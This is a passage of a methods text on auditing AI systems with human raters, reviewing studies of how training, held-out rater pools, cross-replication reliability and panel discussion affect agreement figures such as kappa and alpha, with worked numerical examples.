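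Kappa was 0.496 in the first round, 0.426 in the second, 0.642 in the third and 0.667 in the fourth. Na and colleagues report an overall improvement of 34.5%. They introduced a simplified evaluation protocol before the second round, so the first kappa was measured under a different procedure from the later ones. The drop of 0.07 in the second round could also easily have occurred by chance. The four rounds covered 461 utterances, or about 115 each, which gives each kappa a standard error of roughly 0.06 if the utterances are independent and the categories were about as common as in the finished dataset. The rise of 0.216 in the third round is harder to explain by chance, but it could come from the new protocol, the two earlier discussions, the revised codebook or easier conversations.

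The annotators then labelled the full set of 2,336 utterances with a kappa of 0.639, down from 0.667 in the last training round. At this stage they could see suggestions from a language-model system that Na and colleagues had built and refined with the annotators' feedback. Seeing the same suggestions may have raised the annotators' agreement, or it may have made no difference. Na and colleagues found that the system saved 22.4% of the time on average, but did not report agreement with and without it.

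#### Practice without discussion of cases

Raters also gain experience by doing the work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect better than most studies. Its 25 participants, who included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents, looked for 20 social influence techniques, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and finally the original 30 again from scratch. Everyone received training in the definitions before the first round. A calibration session after that round answered questions but used none of the dialogues as examples, to avoid influencing particular judgments.

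Agreement between annotators barely changed. Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not a statistically significant difference. It rose slightly among the experts (0.383 to 0.405) and stayed flat among the others (0.290 to 0.286). But the annotators became faster, and their reported certainty in their answers rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale. An annotator's confidence is therefore poor evidence that other annotators would agree.

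Annotators used almost the same number of technique labels in both rounds (1,821 and 1,816), but kept only about 65% of their original labels. They used "liking" 25% less often and "labeling" 46% more often. When Markiewicz and colleagues compared each annotator's two sets of labels, the average alpha was 0.442, not far above the agreement between different annotators. Much of the disagreement in this task thus came from annotators being inconsistent or changing their minds, and less from lasting differences in how they read the definitions.

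Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes as growing competence, partly because language models performed slightly better when prompted with the second set of labels. With 30 examples in its prompt, one model scored 0.521 with the first set and 0.536 with the second, on a measure of overlap with the annotators' labels for the other dialogues. But the same 25 people had written those test labels, so the result shows that the later labels were more like the group's other labels, which would also happen if the annotators had settled into shared habits.

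The contrast with PROBAST suggests that discussing and ruling on cases improves agreement more than practice does, but the tasks, raters and measures all differed.

#### Changes to the wording

Agreement may also improve because someone has rewritten the standard. Lee, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Interrater reliability of motor severity scales for hemifacial spasm*, asked six clinicians to score videos of 45 patients with involuntary contractions on one side of the face, using five scales. After the first round, the clinicians removed ambiguous phrases from the scales, agreed on a definition of "fluttering", and added a zero to two scales that had no score for a patient without visible symptoms. They then practised on five other patients and scored the original videos again, 138 to 184 days after the first round.

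Agreement rose on all five scales, as measured by the intraclass correlation, a reliability coefficient for numerical scores that equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On four of the scales, it rose from 0.41–0.47 to 0.53–0.63. On Tunc's scale, the only one whose wording had caused no such problems, it rose from 0.65 to 0.71. The smaller gain on Tunc's scale would make sense if clearer wording produced much of the improvement on the others, although Tunc's scale also had less room to improve. Training did not fully remove the clinicians' personal tendencies, as those who had scored patients more severely than their colleagues in the first round still did so in the second.

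The confidence intervals for the two rounds overlapped on every scale, so Lee and colleagues concluded that training made no significant difference and suggested that future studies could leave it out. This test is too strict, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is significant. It also does not account for the same clinicians scoring the same patients twice. A better method is to resample the patients many times and recalculate the change in agreement each time, much as Markiewicz and colleagues did with their dialogues.

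### Scoring raters against an outside result

A study can show whether training made raters more accurate as well as more consistent if their verdicts can be compared with a result that neither they nor their trainers produced. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) had such a result in *Decreased attenuation difference between non-contrast and portal-venous phases of CT*, a study of adnexal torsion (the twisting of an ovary or fallopian tube). All 165 women in the study had undergone surgery, and the surgical and pathological reports showed that 73 had a torsion and 92 did not.

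Two junior radiologists diagnosed 165 patients from CT scans. Three months later they learned to measure how much brighter the affected tissue became after an injection of contrast dye. A small increase suggests that blood is not reaching the tissue. They practised on 15 patients from outside the study, then diagnosed the original patients again. Their accuracy rose from 67% and 66% to 81% each.

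Because surgery confirmed the diagnoses, the improvement is good evidence that the trainees learned something true about the scans. But the study may exaggerate the benefit. The trainers derived the cut-off for a small increase from 105 of the same 165 patients, although it worked almost as well on the other 60. The study also had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from three more months of work or from seeing the scans a second time.

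Xie and colleagues also compared the two trainees with the consensus of two senior radiologists. With training, kappa rose from 0.29 and 0.24 to 0.75 and 0.72. The trainees' accuracy figures and the number of torsions imply that their kappa with the confirmed diagnosis rose less, from about 0.3 to about 0.6. Training therefore increased their agreement with the seniors more than their agreement with the diagnosis. The seniors' own measurements misclassified 15 patients, an accuracy of 91%, and a trainee who learns a method well will also reproduce some of its errors. Even after successful training, agreement with the trainers can therefore overstate a trainee's accuracy.

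#### When agreement improves more than accuracy

Boquet, Kassambara and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Immune Response Assessment in Colon Cancer by Immunoscore*, found a much wider gap. Four pathologists judged whether the density of two kinds of immune cell was high or low in images from 50 patients with colon cancer. Boquet and colleagues compared their judgements with Immunoscore, an automated test that counts the cells. The pathologists first worked without instructions, then judged the same 50 cases again after studying reference images, including examples at the test's cut-off between low and high.

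Agreement among the pathologists rose from a kappa of 0.34 to 0.57, but their average kappa with the Immunoscore test rose only from 0.47 to 0.54. On average, a pathologist switched from disagreeing with the test to agreeing with it after training in 20% of cases, and from agreeing to disagreeing in 15%. In another 18%, the pathologist disagreed with the test both before and after training. An auditor who saw only the agreement among the pathologists would have greatly overestimated the training's success.

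A rough calculation shows that the pathologists came to share more of their departures from the test. If they had departed from it independently, the expected kappa between any two of them would be about the product of their kappas with the test:

before training: 0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 0.22, against an observed 0.34

after training: 0.54 × 0.54 ≈ 0.29, against an observed 0.57

The excess grew from 0.12 to 0.28. A shared convention would have this effect, but so would training that removed careless mistakes, because errors the pathologists already shared, such as overestimating certain patterns of cells, would then stand out more.

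Immunoscore is also a weaker reference than surgery. It measures cell density, and the comparison did not use these 50 patients' later outcomes. Boquet and several co-authors, who concluded that the test outperforms expert pathologists, worked for its maker, Veracyte. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that 16 reference images were not enough to teach four experts to reproduce the software's classification by eye.

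In an AI audit, raters' judgments can be checked against outside results mainly on matters of fact, such as whether a quotation in a response is genuine. If training makes raters more accurate at spotting false quotations, this shows that they are careful, but not that they have learned the right reading of "needlessly".

### Making the two figures comparable

A before-and-after comparison requires two sets of items that are equally hard and have similar breach rates. Suppose two raters each catch 80% of real breaches and wrongly flag 10% of compliant responses, and their mistakes are independent. If half of the responses are real breaches, the raters' kappa is 0.49. If only a tenth are, it is 0.31, although the raters are equally accurate in both cases. A project that drew its practice items from a model with the lower breach rate and its later items from one with the higher rate would report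 a large gain in kappa even if training had no effect, while raw agreement would fall from 81% to 75%.

Using the same items twice avoids this problem, but raters who have discussed an item may remember the ruling when they see it again, and their agreement will then partly reflect memory. Kaiser and colleagues could not reuse their first 20 studies for this reason. Xie and colleagues and Lee and colleagues trained their raters on separate cases and left months between the two readings. An auditor can likewise set aside some responses that nobody discusses. Few audits can wait three months, but using a large set of responses and changing their order would also make individual verdicts harder to remember.

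Even with matched items, practice rather than training could explain a change in agreement. Ruling this out requires a comparison group that does the same work with less training, as in the randomised study by da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017), *Effect of standardized training on the reliability of the Cochrane risk*.

If the guidelines change between rounds, each agreement figure should be reported with the version the raters used. Better still, the project can finish revising the guidelines, then test raters who took no part in the revision before and after training them on the final version. If raters will see a model's suggestions in the main task, the auditor can hide them for a random share of items and compare agreement with and without them.

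The meaning of "before" also varies. *Interobserver variability and accuracy of p16/Ki-67 dual immunocytochemical staining*, a study of cervical smear tests, reports a kappa of 0.70 between three laboratories before additional training and 0.86 after it, but the staff had already had initial training. Raters who worked on a developer's previous audit may likewise still follow its conventions, in which case their starting agreement will be high and the new training will seem to have added little.

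Finally, an audit that runs for months needs to measure agreement again well after training, because raters may forget rulings or develop new habits. In *Can we improve the diagnosis of invasion in encapsulated follicular-patterned thyroid tumors?*, an international e-learning project, participants' median kappa with an expert consensus rose from 0.236 to 0.324 after a lecture and was still 0.317 in a later third round. The gain was small, though 43% of participants improved further between the second and third rounds.

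### A minimum report

An audit that cites agreement among trained raters should give at least:

- the agreement before and after training, calculated with the same measure and with a confidence interval for the change
- the results for matched items, meaning the same undiscussed responses both times or, failing that, two randomly chosen sets
- how often each rater gave each verdict at each stage
- agreement calculated from the raters' own labels, before any adjudication.

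The last requirement takes little effort. *Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials* (2026) meets it in an evaluation of health information written by ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Three experts first rated the information independently, with kappas between 0.68 and 0.82 for the individual items on a quality checklist. They then discussed 14 discrepancies among 192 item scores, went with the majority where they could not agree, and reached 100% agreement. The paper reports both results, so readers can see that the 100% figure came from the discussion.

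Verdict rates matter because training can change an audit's finding as well as the raters' consistency. Suppose the two raters from the opening example judge the same 100 responses before and after training. The later figures are invented too:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both find a breach | 30 | 22 |
| Only Rater A does | 15 | 4 |
| Only Rater B does | 5 | 2 |
| Neither does | 50 | 72 |
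| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Breach rate, Rater A | 45% | 26% |
| Breach rate, Rater B | 35% | 24% |

A reader who saw only the second kappa would conclude that the raters were reliable, and would miss that training also cut the average breach rate from 40% to 25%, which makes the model look much better. The drop may be justified if the raters had been overlooking the word "needlessly". To find out, the auditor can find the responses that both raters changed from breach to compliant, and look in the guidelines or the training transcript for the ruling that led to the change.

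## Separate pools with different training

To test whether people with a different trainer would reach the same verdicts, an auditor can give the same responses to a held-out pool. A before-and-after comparison cannot show this.

### Setting up a held-out pool

The two pools should differ in their training and in as little else as possible. The surest method is to recruit one group of people and divide it at random before anyone receives training. If the developer's raters are already at work, the auditor can recruit similar people in the same way, pay them a flat rate, and exclude anyone who has rated for the developer. Both pools judge the same responses on the same form. Held-out raters need some practice with the form, but the auditor should not tell them which judgments of the practice items are correct.

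They can judge a sample of the audit's responses if the sample is large enough. With 100 responses and evenly balanced verdicts, a kappa of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09. With 400 responses the standard error is about 0.04, and a gap of 0.1 between within-pool and cross-pool agreement begins to be distinguishable from sampling error.

Besides telling raters not to talk to each other, the auditor should give each pool its own supervisor and chat channel and keep a record of every answer supervisors give. Raters ask questions during a long project, and an answer such as "predictions of failure count as breaches" amounts to training. At the end, the auditor can ask raters whether they discussed the work with anyone or saw another pool's materials.

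How the held-out raters should prepare depends on what the auditor wants to know:

| Preparation of the held-out pool | Question that its verdicts help to answer |
|---|---|
| Raters read the published standard and practise with the form | Would a careful reader without training reach the audit's verdicts? |
| An outside trainer teaches them from the developer's materials | Can other people teach the developer's reading? |
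| An outside trainer writes new materials from the published standard | Does the standard lead separately trained raters to the same verdicts? |

If the main pool counts predictions of failure as breaches and an untrained pool doesn't, a third pool, trained by someone using only the published standard, can help explain why. If its raters agree with the main pool, the main pool's training probably drew attention to something in the text. If they agree with the untrained raters, the main pool has probably learned a convention. The audit also has to report whether held-out raters may see the developer guidelines, which is a separate choice.

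### A randomised comparison of two kinds of training

da Costa and colleagues ran a small randomised study with much of this design. Their raters used the Cochrane risk of bias tool, a checklist for judging whether flaws in a clinical trial may have distorted its results. The raters recorded a low, unclear or high risk on six items, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were receiving.

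The novices were four doctoral students in physical therapy who had never assessed risk of bias. Two were randomly assigned to minimal training and two to intensive training. All four attended the same one-hour lecture. The minimal pair then received only optional reading: an article about the tool and a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook. The intensive pair received standardised instructions, discussed them with an experienced rater, and practised on ten articles. The rater reviewed their assessments with them after the fifth and tenth articles. The intensive training took about eight hours.

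All four students judged 56 trials of physical therapy for knee osteoarthritis. Two experienced raters judged the same trials, and da Costa and colleagues treated their consensus as the reference. The members of each student pair worked separately, then settled their disagreements, and da Costa and colleagues compared the pair's joint verdicts with the reference. Kappa, with partial credit for neighbouring verdicts, varied across the six items:

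| | Minimal training | Intensive training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two students | 0.00 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Agreement of their joint verdicts with the reference | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

The widest gap for the intensive pair concerned the blinding of outcome assessors, or whether the people measuring the results knew which treatment each patient had received. The two students agreed perfectly with each other (kappa 1.00), but their kappa with the reference was only 0.41. If they used the three verdicts about as often as the reference pair did, they must have differed from it on at least 22% of the trials. Independent slips by the students can't explain this, because those would also have made the students disagree with each other. Either the students shared a reading that the experienced raters did not, or the experienced raters made mistakes. An audit that reported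 only the students' agreement with each other would leave out their disagreement with the reference.

Training also brought the students closer to the reference on all six items. The gains ranged from about 0.1 to 0.52, but only two were statistically significant: 0.30 for allocation concealment (whether recruiters could foresee a patient's treatment group) and 0.52 for incomplete outcome data. Da Costa and colleagues concluded that intensive training might reduce variation between research groups.

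The study did not test that directly, because the reference was not independent of the training. The experienced raters used the same standardised instructions as the intensively trained pair, and one of them was the trainer. The study's protocol, *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* (da Costa, Resta and colleagues, 2014), also describes rules that went beyond the Cochrane Handbook. For incomplete outcome data, the item on which intensive training produced the largest gain, the instructions set thresholds for how many patients could drop out before the risk counted as high. The thresholds may be sensible, since da Costa and colleagues based them on research linking drop-out to bias. But raters who had read only the Handbook would not have known them, so part of the gain may have come from learning the reference pair's own rules.

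Because each group had only one pair of students, the study also can't separate the effect of training from the students' personalities. There are only six ways to assign four people to two groups of two, so even if training had no effect, the pair most inclined to agree would have ended up in the intensive group one time in six. The reported p-values below 0.001 for agreement within pairs do not account for this. But the difference was at least 0.62 on every item, so training is still the most likely explanation.

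The students' expectations may also have contributed. Nobody told them which training they had received, but all four guessed correctly when asked at the end. They said their guesses had not affected their work, though students who realise they have received the lesser training may try less hard. A larger study could assign many raters to each kind of training and take its reference verdicts from experts trained elsewhere.

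Discussion also did not make up for the minimal pair's lack of training. Their joint verdicts on incomplete outcome data had a kappa of only 0.10 with the reference. Parallel grant panels offer more evidence on whether separate groups reach the same conclusions after discussion.

### Newcomers to a rating project

Whenever a new rater joins an experienced team, the project gains a held-out pool of one rater. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) had three psychologists decide whether news articles and Reddit posts contained stigma about mental illness. In the second round, pairwise agreement (AC1) ranged from 0.51 to 0.81. A new annotator then replaced one of the three. In the third round, the newcomer's agreement with the two veterans was 0.08 and 0.11, while the veterans' agreement with each other was 0.49. The newcomer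 found stigma in 66.7% of the 150 texts, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the veterans.

At first sight, the newcomer seems not to have understood the task. But the published percentages are enough to reconstruct how often each pair flagged the same texts, and to calculate Cohen's kappa:

| | Both flagged | Only one flagged | AC1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two veterans | 18 | 46 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
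| Newcomer and first veteran | 38 | 69 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Newcomer and second veteran | 35 | 67 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

The newcomer agreed with the veterans about as well as they agreed with each other, as measured by Cohen's kappa. The veterans' AC1 is higher largely because they both left many texts unflagged. The newcomer flagged 38 of the 45 texts that the first veteran flagged and 35 of the second veteran's 37. An annotator who flagged two-thirds of the texts at random would have flagged about 30 of the first veteran's and 25 of the second's. The newcomer recognised most of what the veterans called stigma, but set a much lower threshold. That difference in threshold alone would more than double the breach rate in an audit.

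The veterans may have learned their higher threshold in the earlier rounds, where the team discussed disagreements and used them to refine its rules. But in the third round Baes and colleagues also introduced a new decision rule telling annotators to distinguish texts that display stigma from texts that merely discuss it. The newcomer may have found this rule hard to apply, or may simply see stigma readily. Telling these explanations apart would require several newcomers, some with the veterans' training and some without.

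Newcomers can also test whether written guidelines are enough without the people who wrote them. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, wanted to reuse another team's guidelines for rating the quality of peer reviews. Two new annotators, both experts in language processing, applied them to 30 reviews. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.46 for overall quality, and for the 12 aspects it ranged from −0.32 for fairness to 0.27 for sentiment. Kuznetsov and colleagues report an average of 0.18 across the aspects, but this is correct only if one ignores the minus signs; with them, the average is about zero.

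Kuznetsov and colleagues concluded that the guidelines might be insufficient for independent use without further instruction and training. They wrote new guidelines with six aspects and reported alpha for three of them, with an average of 0.55. But two of the three annotators had refined the new guidelines by labelling and discussing the same 30 reviews, so some of the agreement may have come from settling those particular cases. Nobody had reported how well the original annotators agreed with each other. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the first team had conventions that weren't in the guidelines, or whether the aspects were hard for everyone to judge.

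### Cross-replication reliability

Agreement between pools is hard to interpret without knowing the agreement within them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports on language models that repeated the annotation work of 14 published studies. In the seven studies where people agreed best with each other, with an average alpha of 0.61, all but one of the models agreed with people at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, where people agreed less with each other, the same models agreed with people at only 0.29 to 0.44. A cross-pool figure of 0.40 could therefore mean that two pools read a standard differently, or that the task is hard and the pools are as similar as they could be.

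Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, developed a pair of measures for this problem. Cross-kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that compares only raters from different pools:

cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

To find the observed disagreement, the auditor pairs every rater in one pool with every rater in the other and calculates how often they give different verdicts on the same response. To find the expected disagreement, the auditor pairs verdicts from the two pools regardless of which response they concern and calculates how often they differ. The pools may have different numbers of raters. With one rater in each, cross-kappa equals Cohen's kappa.

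Suppose that two trained raters and two held-out raters judge ten responses:

| Number of responses | Trained raters who find a breach | Held-out raters who find a breach | Disagreeing pairs per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 |

Of the 40 pairs, 12 disagree, so the observed disagreement is 0.30. The trained raters record a breach in 55% of their verdicts and the held-out raters in 35%. If these verdicts fell at random, a trained and a held-out rater would disagree with probability 0.55 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.515. This gives:

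cross-kappa = 1 − 0.30 / 0.515 ≈ 0.42

Agreement within the pools is much higher. Each pair of colleagues disagrees on only one response, and Cohen's kappa is 0.80 for the trained pair and 0.78 for the held-out pair. To take this into account, Wong and colleagues divide cross-kappa by the geometric mean of the two within-pool figures:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa in pool 1 × kappa in pool 2)

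In the example this is 0.42 / √(0.80 × 0.78) ≈ 0.53. A value near 1 would mean that raters agreed with the other pool about as well as with their own. The value is lower here mainly because of the two responses on which each pool was unanimous but the two pools disagreed. An auditor would look at those first.

In the three-component model, the normalised measure estimates T / (T + C) when two pools have equally strong conventions. This is the share of a pool's consistent judgment that comes from the response itself. In the convention case, it is 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43.

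#### Facial expressions in three cities

Wong and colleagues applied both measures to almost four million judgments of facial expressions in short videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur used the same platform and form, and marked which of 30 emotions they saw, or that they were unsure. Four of the comparisons show how differently the pools could relate to each other:

| Emotion | Cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
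|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Contemplation | Budapest, Kuala Lumpur | 0.12, 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Auditors should worry about results like the one for contentment. Raters within each city agreed moderately or well with one another, but agreement between the cities was no better than chance. A researcher with data from only one city could not have detected this. The cross-kappa for awe is also low, but mainly because raters within each city hardly agreed with one another.

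Raters in Kuala Lumpur had the highest within-pool kappa on all 31 labels. But on 29 of those labels, the normalised measure puts Budapest's raters closer to Mexico City's than to Kuala Lumpur's, so much of the extra agreement in Kuala Lumpur was specific to that pool. The data do not show what caused it, because the cities differed in culture and language, and perhaps in what local staff told the raters. An auditor who wants to isolate the effect of training should draw both pools from the same population.

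Normalised values become unstable when agreement within a pool is close to zero. Raters in Mexico City had a kappa of 0.02 for shame, and the city's normalised figures were above 2, although the measure is meant to have a maximum of 1. Wong and colleagues did not derive confidence intervals, but they suggest estimating them by resampling the data. An audit should report the within-pool and cross-pool figures beside the normalised one.

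For comparisons with experts, Wong and colleagues suggest dividing by the experts' agreement alone. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) similarly uses experts' agreement on each criterion as the benchmark for crowd workers and a model. However, if the experts trained together, the benchmark partly reflects their shared conventions.

#### Repeated datasets

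A pool's overall results can be stable even when its raters often disagree. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, examined nine datasets whose creators had collected the labels several times. In five of them, raters chose which people, places, events or organisations were relevant to a news video. Agreement within each repetition was low, with an alpha of 0.25 to 0.44, but agreement between repetitions was about as high. The share of raters who marked each item as relevant also correlated at 0.85 or more between repetitions.

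This stability is weaker evidence than it may appear. The repetitions of the video tasks used the same platform and hiring criteria, and people could take part more than once. Inel and colleagues found substantially different groups of raters in only one of the nine datasets, the one on facial expressions, which was also the one with low stability. Raters as similar as those in the video tasks may share conventions, which would recur in every repetition.

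In another dataset, ratings changed over time. Raters scored how similar two words were, and two new pools scored the same pairs about 20 years later. The new pools had alphas of 0.57 and 0.50, and their cross-pool agreement was 0.53, or about 0.99 when normalised. Their agreement with the original raters was 0.49 and 0.44, or about 0.8 when normalised. Some of the pairs with large changes were topical, such as "Maradona" with "football" and "Arafat" with "peace", which the original raters had scored much higher. A held-out pool should therefore work at about the same time as the main pool, especially if the responses concern current events.

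#### Safety ratings of AI systems

Researchers have also used cross-replication reliability on ratings of AI safety, but mostly to compare demographic groups. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The same 104 raters, all living in the United States, had judged every conversation. The paper divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means the group's members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

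White men had the highest significant ratio, 1.26, with agreement of 0.218 among themselves and 0.173 with others. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute this cohesion to the men's strong tendency to call conversations safe, by nearly three to one. Asian women had a ratio of 0.54, so they agreed less with each other than with other raters. Later studies of image generators found similar patterns. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), the ratios for broad groups by age, ethnicity or gender were between 0.97 and 1.12. Narrower groups can be more distinctive. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports a ratio of 1.03 for Generation Z as a whole and 1.38 for its Black members.

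These comparisons matter for choosing raters, since a held-out pool with a different demographic mix could disagree with the main pool for reasons unrelated to training. But they don't measure the effect of training. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) comes closer, because it compares a diverse crowd with experts who rated images according to guidelines. On average, 4.09 of the five experts gave an image and its prompt the same rating. However, the crowd and the experts differed in background as well as instructions, so the guidelines may not fully explain a difference between their ratings.

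### Telling a convention from carelessness

If an untrained pool disagrees with the main pool, the developer may reply that the untrained raters were careless. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet separate disagreement worth preserving from disagreement caused by, for example, poor training in one pool. An auditor can build checks into the task to collect evidence about which kind of disagreement it is.

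#### Repeat items and comprehension checks

Showing annotators some responses twice, well apart, tests how consistent each annotator is. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this method when annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses. They were highly consistent when they saw a pair again with the responses in reverse order, and they gave pairs of identical responses the maximum score in 46 of 48 ratings. But agreement between annotators (alpha) was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.61 for similarity of form. Inattention therefore probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement about meaning. The annotators probably disagreed about what makes two meanings similar.

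Consistency alone is not enough, because a rater who marks everything as compliant will be perfectly consistent. Comprehension checks can catch such raters. The safest checks are questions about the content of a response, such as which chapters the model advised the novelist to cut. An auditor can also include a few responses that are clear-cut under the published rule, such as a reply that only insults the user. But screening raters on whether they consider predictions of rejection harsh would remove everyone who rejects the main pool's convention.

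Scores for rater quality can have the same effect. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) uses a score that measures how well each rater agrees with the others. If an auditor calculated such a score across both pools, held-out raters would lose points whenever they departed from the trained pool's convention. Auditors should set exclusion rules before seeing the verdicts, apply them to both pools, and report the results with and without the excluded raters. The 104 raters in the chatbot study, for instance, exclude 19 whom the dataset's creators considered unreliable.

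#### Larger pools

Because averaging reduces noise but not convention, larger panels can help to separate the two. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) proposes measuring the reliability of averaged ratings by having a second panel repeat the work. The figures below are correlations between trained and untrained raters, using the invented variances from the three-component model:

| | Single raters | Panels of ten | Very large panels |
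|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained raters notice the same features, but less consistently | 0.46 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Trained raters share an added convention | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Agreement between a single trained rater and a single untrained rater looks similar whether the untrained raters are merely inconsistent or the trained raters share a convention. With panels of ten, agreement is close to perfect in the first case but well below that in the second. The correlation would also level off at 0.65 if the untrained raters completely missed a feature that the others were trained to notice, so the auditor still needs a separately trained pool.

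The number of raters needed depends on the task. Inel and colleagues drew random groups of raters from each dataset and increased the group size until the standard deviation of alpha across draws was no more than 0.01. This took 6 to 14 raters for the video tasks, but around 90 for classifying 20 product reviews. Their criterion was strict, and an auditor looking for a large gap between pools can manage with fewer raters.

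An audit also needs a minimum number of raters to show that a gap is not due to the particular people in each pool. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested their ratios by repeatedly shuffling the demographic labels among raters and recalculating the ratios. An auditor can shuffle the pool labels in the same way. With two raters in each pool, there are only three ways to divide the four people into pairs, so even the clearest gap would occur by chance one time in three. Three raters per pool give ten possible divisions and four give 35, so if the pools are of equal size, each needs at least four raters for the gap to be potentially significant at the usual 5% level.

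#### The pattern of disagreements

Careless errors tend to be scattered across responses, while a convention affects particular kinds of response and usually pushes verdicts in one direction. In the stigma study, the newcomer flagged 62 texts that the first veteran did not, and the first veteran flagged only 7 that the newcomer did not. For the second veteran, the counts were 65 and 2. This imbalance suggests that the newcomer and the veterans used different thresholds, but it does not show whose was right.

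An auditor can learn more by recording features of each response, such as whether it predicts failure, before looking at the verdicts. Suppose that 30% of all responses predict failure, but 18 of the 20 responses that the pools disagree on do so. Random lapses would rarely produce such a high proportion. Anyone who compares enough features will eventually find one that seems to explain the disagreements, so the auditor should check the pattern on a fresh set of responses.

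## Parallel groups that discuss the same cases

Raters with the same training can still develop different conventions when they discuss cases. In da Costa and colleagues' study, instruction and discussion both shaped the students' joint verdicts. To isolate the effect of discussion, researchers can give several groups the same instructions and cases, have each group discuss the cases separately, and measure agreement within and between groups before and after. If discussion corrects individual mistakes, both kinds of agreement should rise, but if it creates separate conventions, only agreement within groups should rise.

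### Four grant panels

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, ran this experiment with grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers into four panels, three meeting in person and one by video. The panels worked from a shared set of 25 cancer research applications, and each application went to between two and four panels.

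In each panel, three reviewers independently scored an application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). NIH attaches a word such as "exceptional" or "outstanding" to each score but leaves the words undefined so that reviewers can use their own judgment. The panel then discussed only the half of its applications with the best average scores. After each discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores. The other members recorded theirs privately, but were expected to say so if they went outside the reviewers' range.

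| Krippendorff's alpha | Within panels (average) | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Three reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| All panel members, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

After discussion, the members of each panel agreed much more with each other, but agreement between the panels fell to about chance level. Pier and colleagues had predicted that discussion would bring the panels closer together.

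The between-panel figure starts higher because it compares averages of three reviewers instead of single scores. If reviewers' errors are independent, the standard formula for averages predicts the agreement between panels from the agreement within them:

before discussion: 3 × 0.090 / (1 + 2 × 0.090) ≈ 0.23, against an observed 0.231

after discussion: 3 × 0.553 / (1 + 2 × 0.553) ≈ 0.79, against an observed 0.095

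So before the meetings, reviewers agreed with their own panel no more than with other panels. If discussion had only removed individual mistakes, the panels should have agreed closely with each other afterwards.

### Score calibration talk

Pier and colleagues searched the recordings for an explanation and found 71 episodes of what they call "score calibration talk", in which reviewers discussed why an application deserved a particular score. In 56 of them, a reviewer explained their own score. In the other 15, someone challenged another person's score. For example, one panellist told a reviewer, "Your comments are meaner than your score". The episodes took about 31 minutes in total.

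One challenge concerned an application with the pseudonym Molloy. In each of two panels, its three reviewers had given it an average of 3.0 before the meeting. After one of these panels discussed several concerns, all three reviewers announced a final score of 4. The chair began to ask whether anyone would score outside that range, but broke off to say that the concerns were "pretty serious" and that "four is a very high score". Another panellist agreed. One reviewer changed her score to 5, and the other two immediately did the same. The members of that panel gave the application an average of 5.0, compared with 3.0 in the other panel.

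The panel had already heard the concerns, and the chair commented only on which score they deserved. If the reviewers had stayed at 4, the two panels would probably have ended one point apart instead of two. In an audit, a supervisor who says "that's quite harsh for a pass" could have the same effect on every rater in the room.

Panels with more challenges also had more score changes (a correlation of 0.98), but the number of times reviewers explained their own scores was only weakly correlated with score changes (0.11). Both correlations come from only four panels, and Pier and colleagues do not claim that the discussion caused the changes.

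### How far the panel evidence goes

The fall in agreement between panels from 0.231 to −0.052 is partly an artefact, because the first figure covers all 25 applications and the second only those that panels discussed. Pier and colleagues report in a note that, for the discussed applications alone, agreement between panels before discussion was −0.012, so it was close to zero both before and after discussion. Agreement within panels rose even more steeply than in the table, from −0.224 to 0.553 for the three reviewers.

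These starting values are low partly because the discussed applications had all received good scores. Alpha compares disagreement about each application with the differences between applications, so it falls when the applications are similar. The full set was also unusually uniform, since all 25 eventually won funding. An auditor who measures agreement only on disputed responses will face the same problem, because the clear cases are missing.

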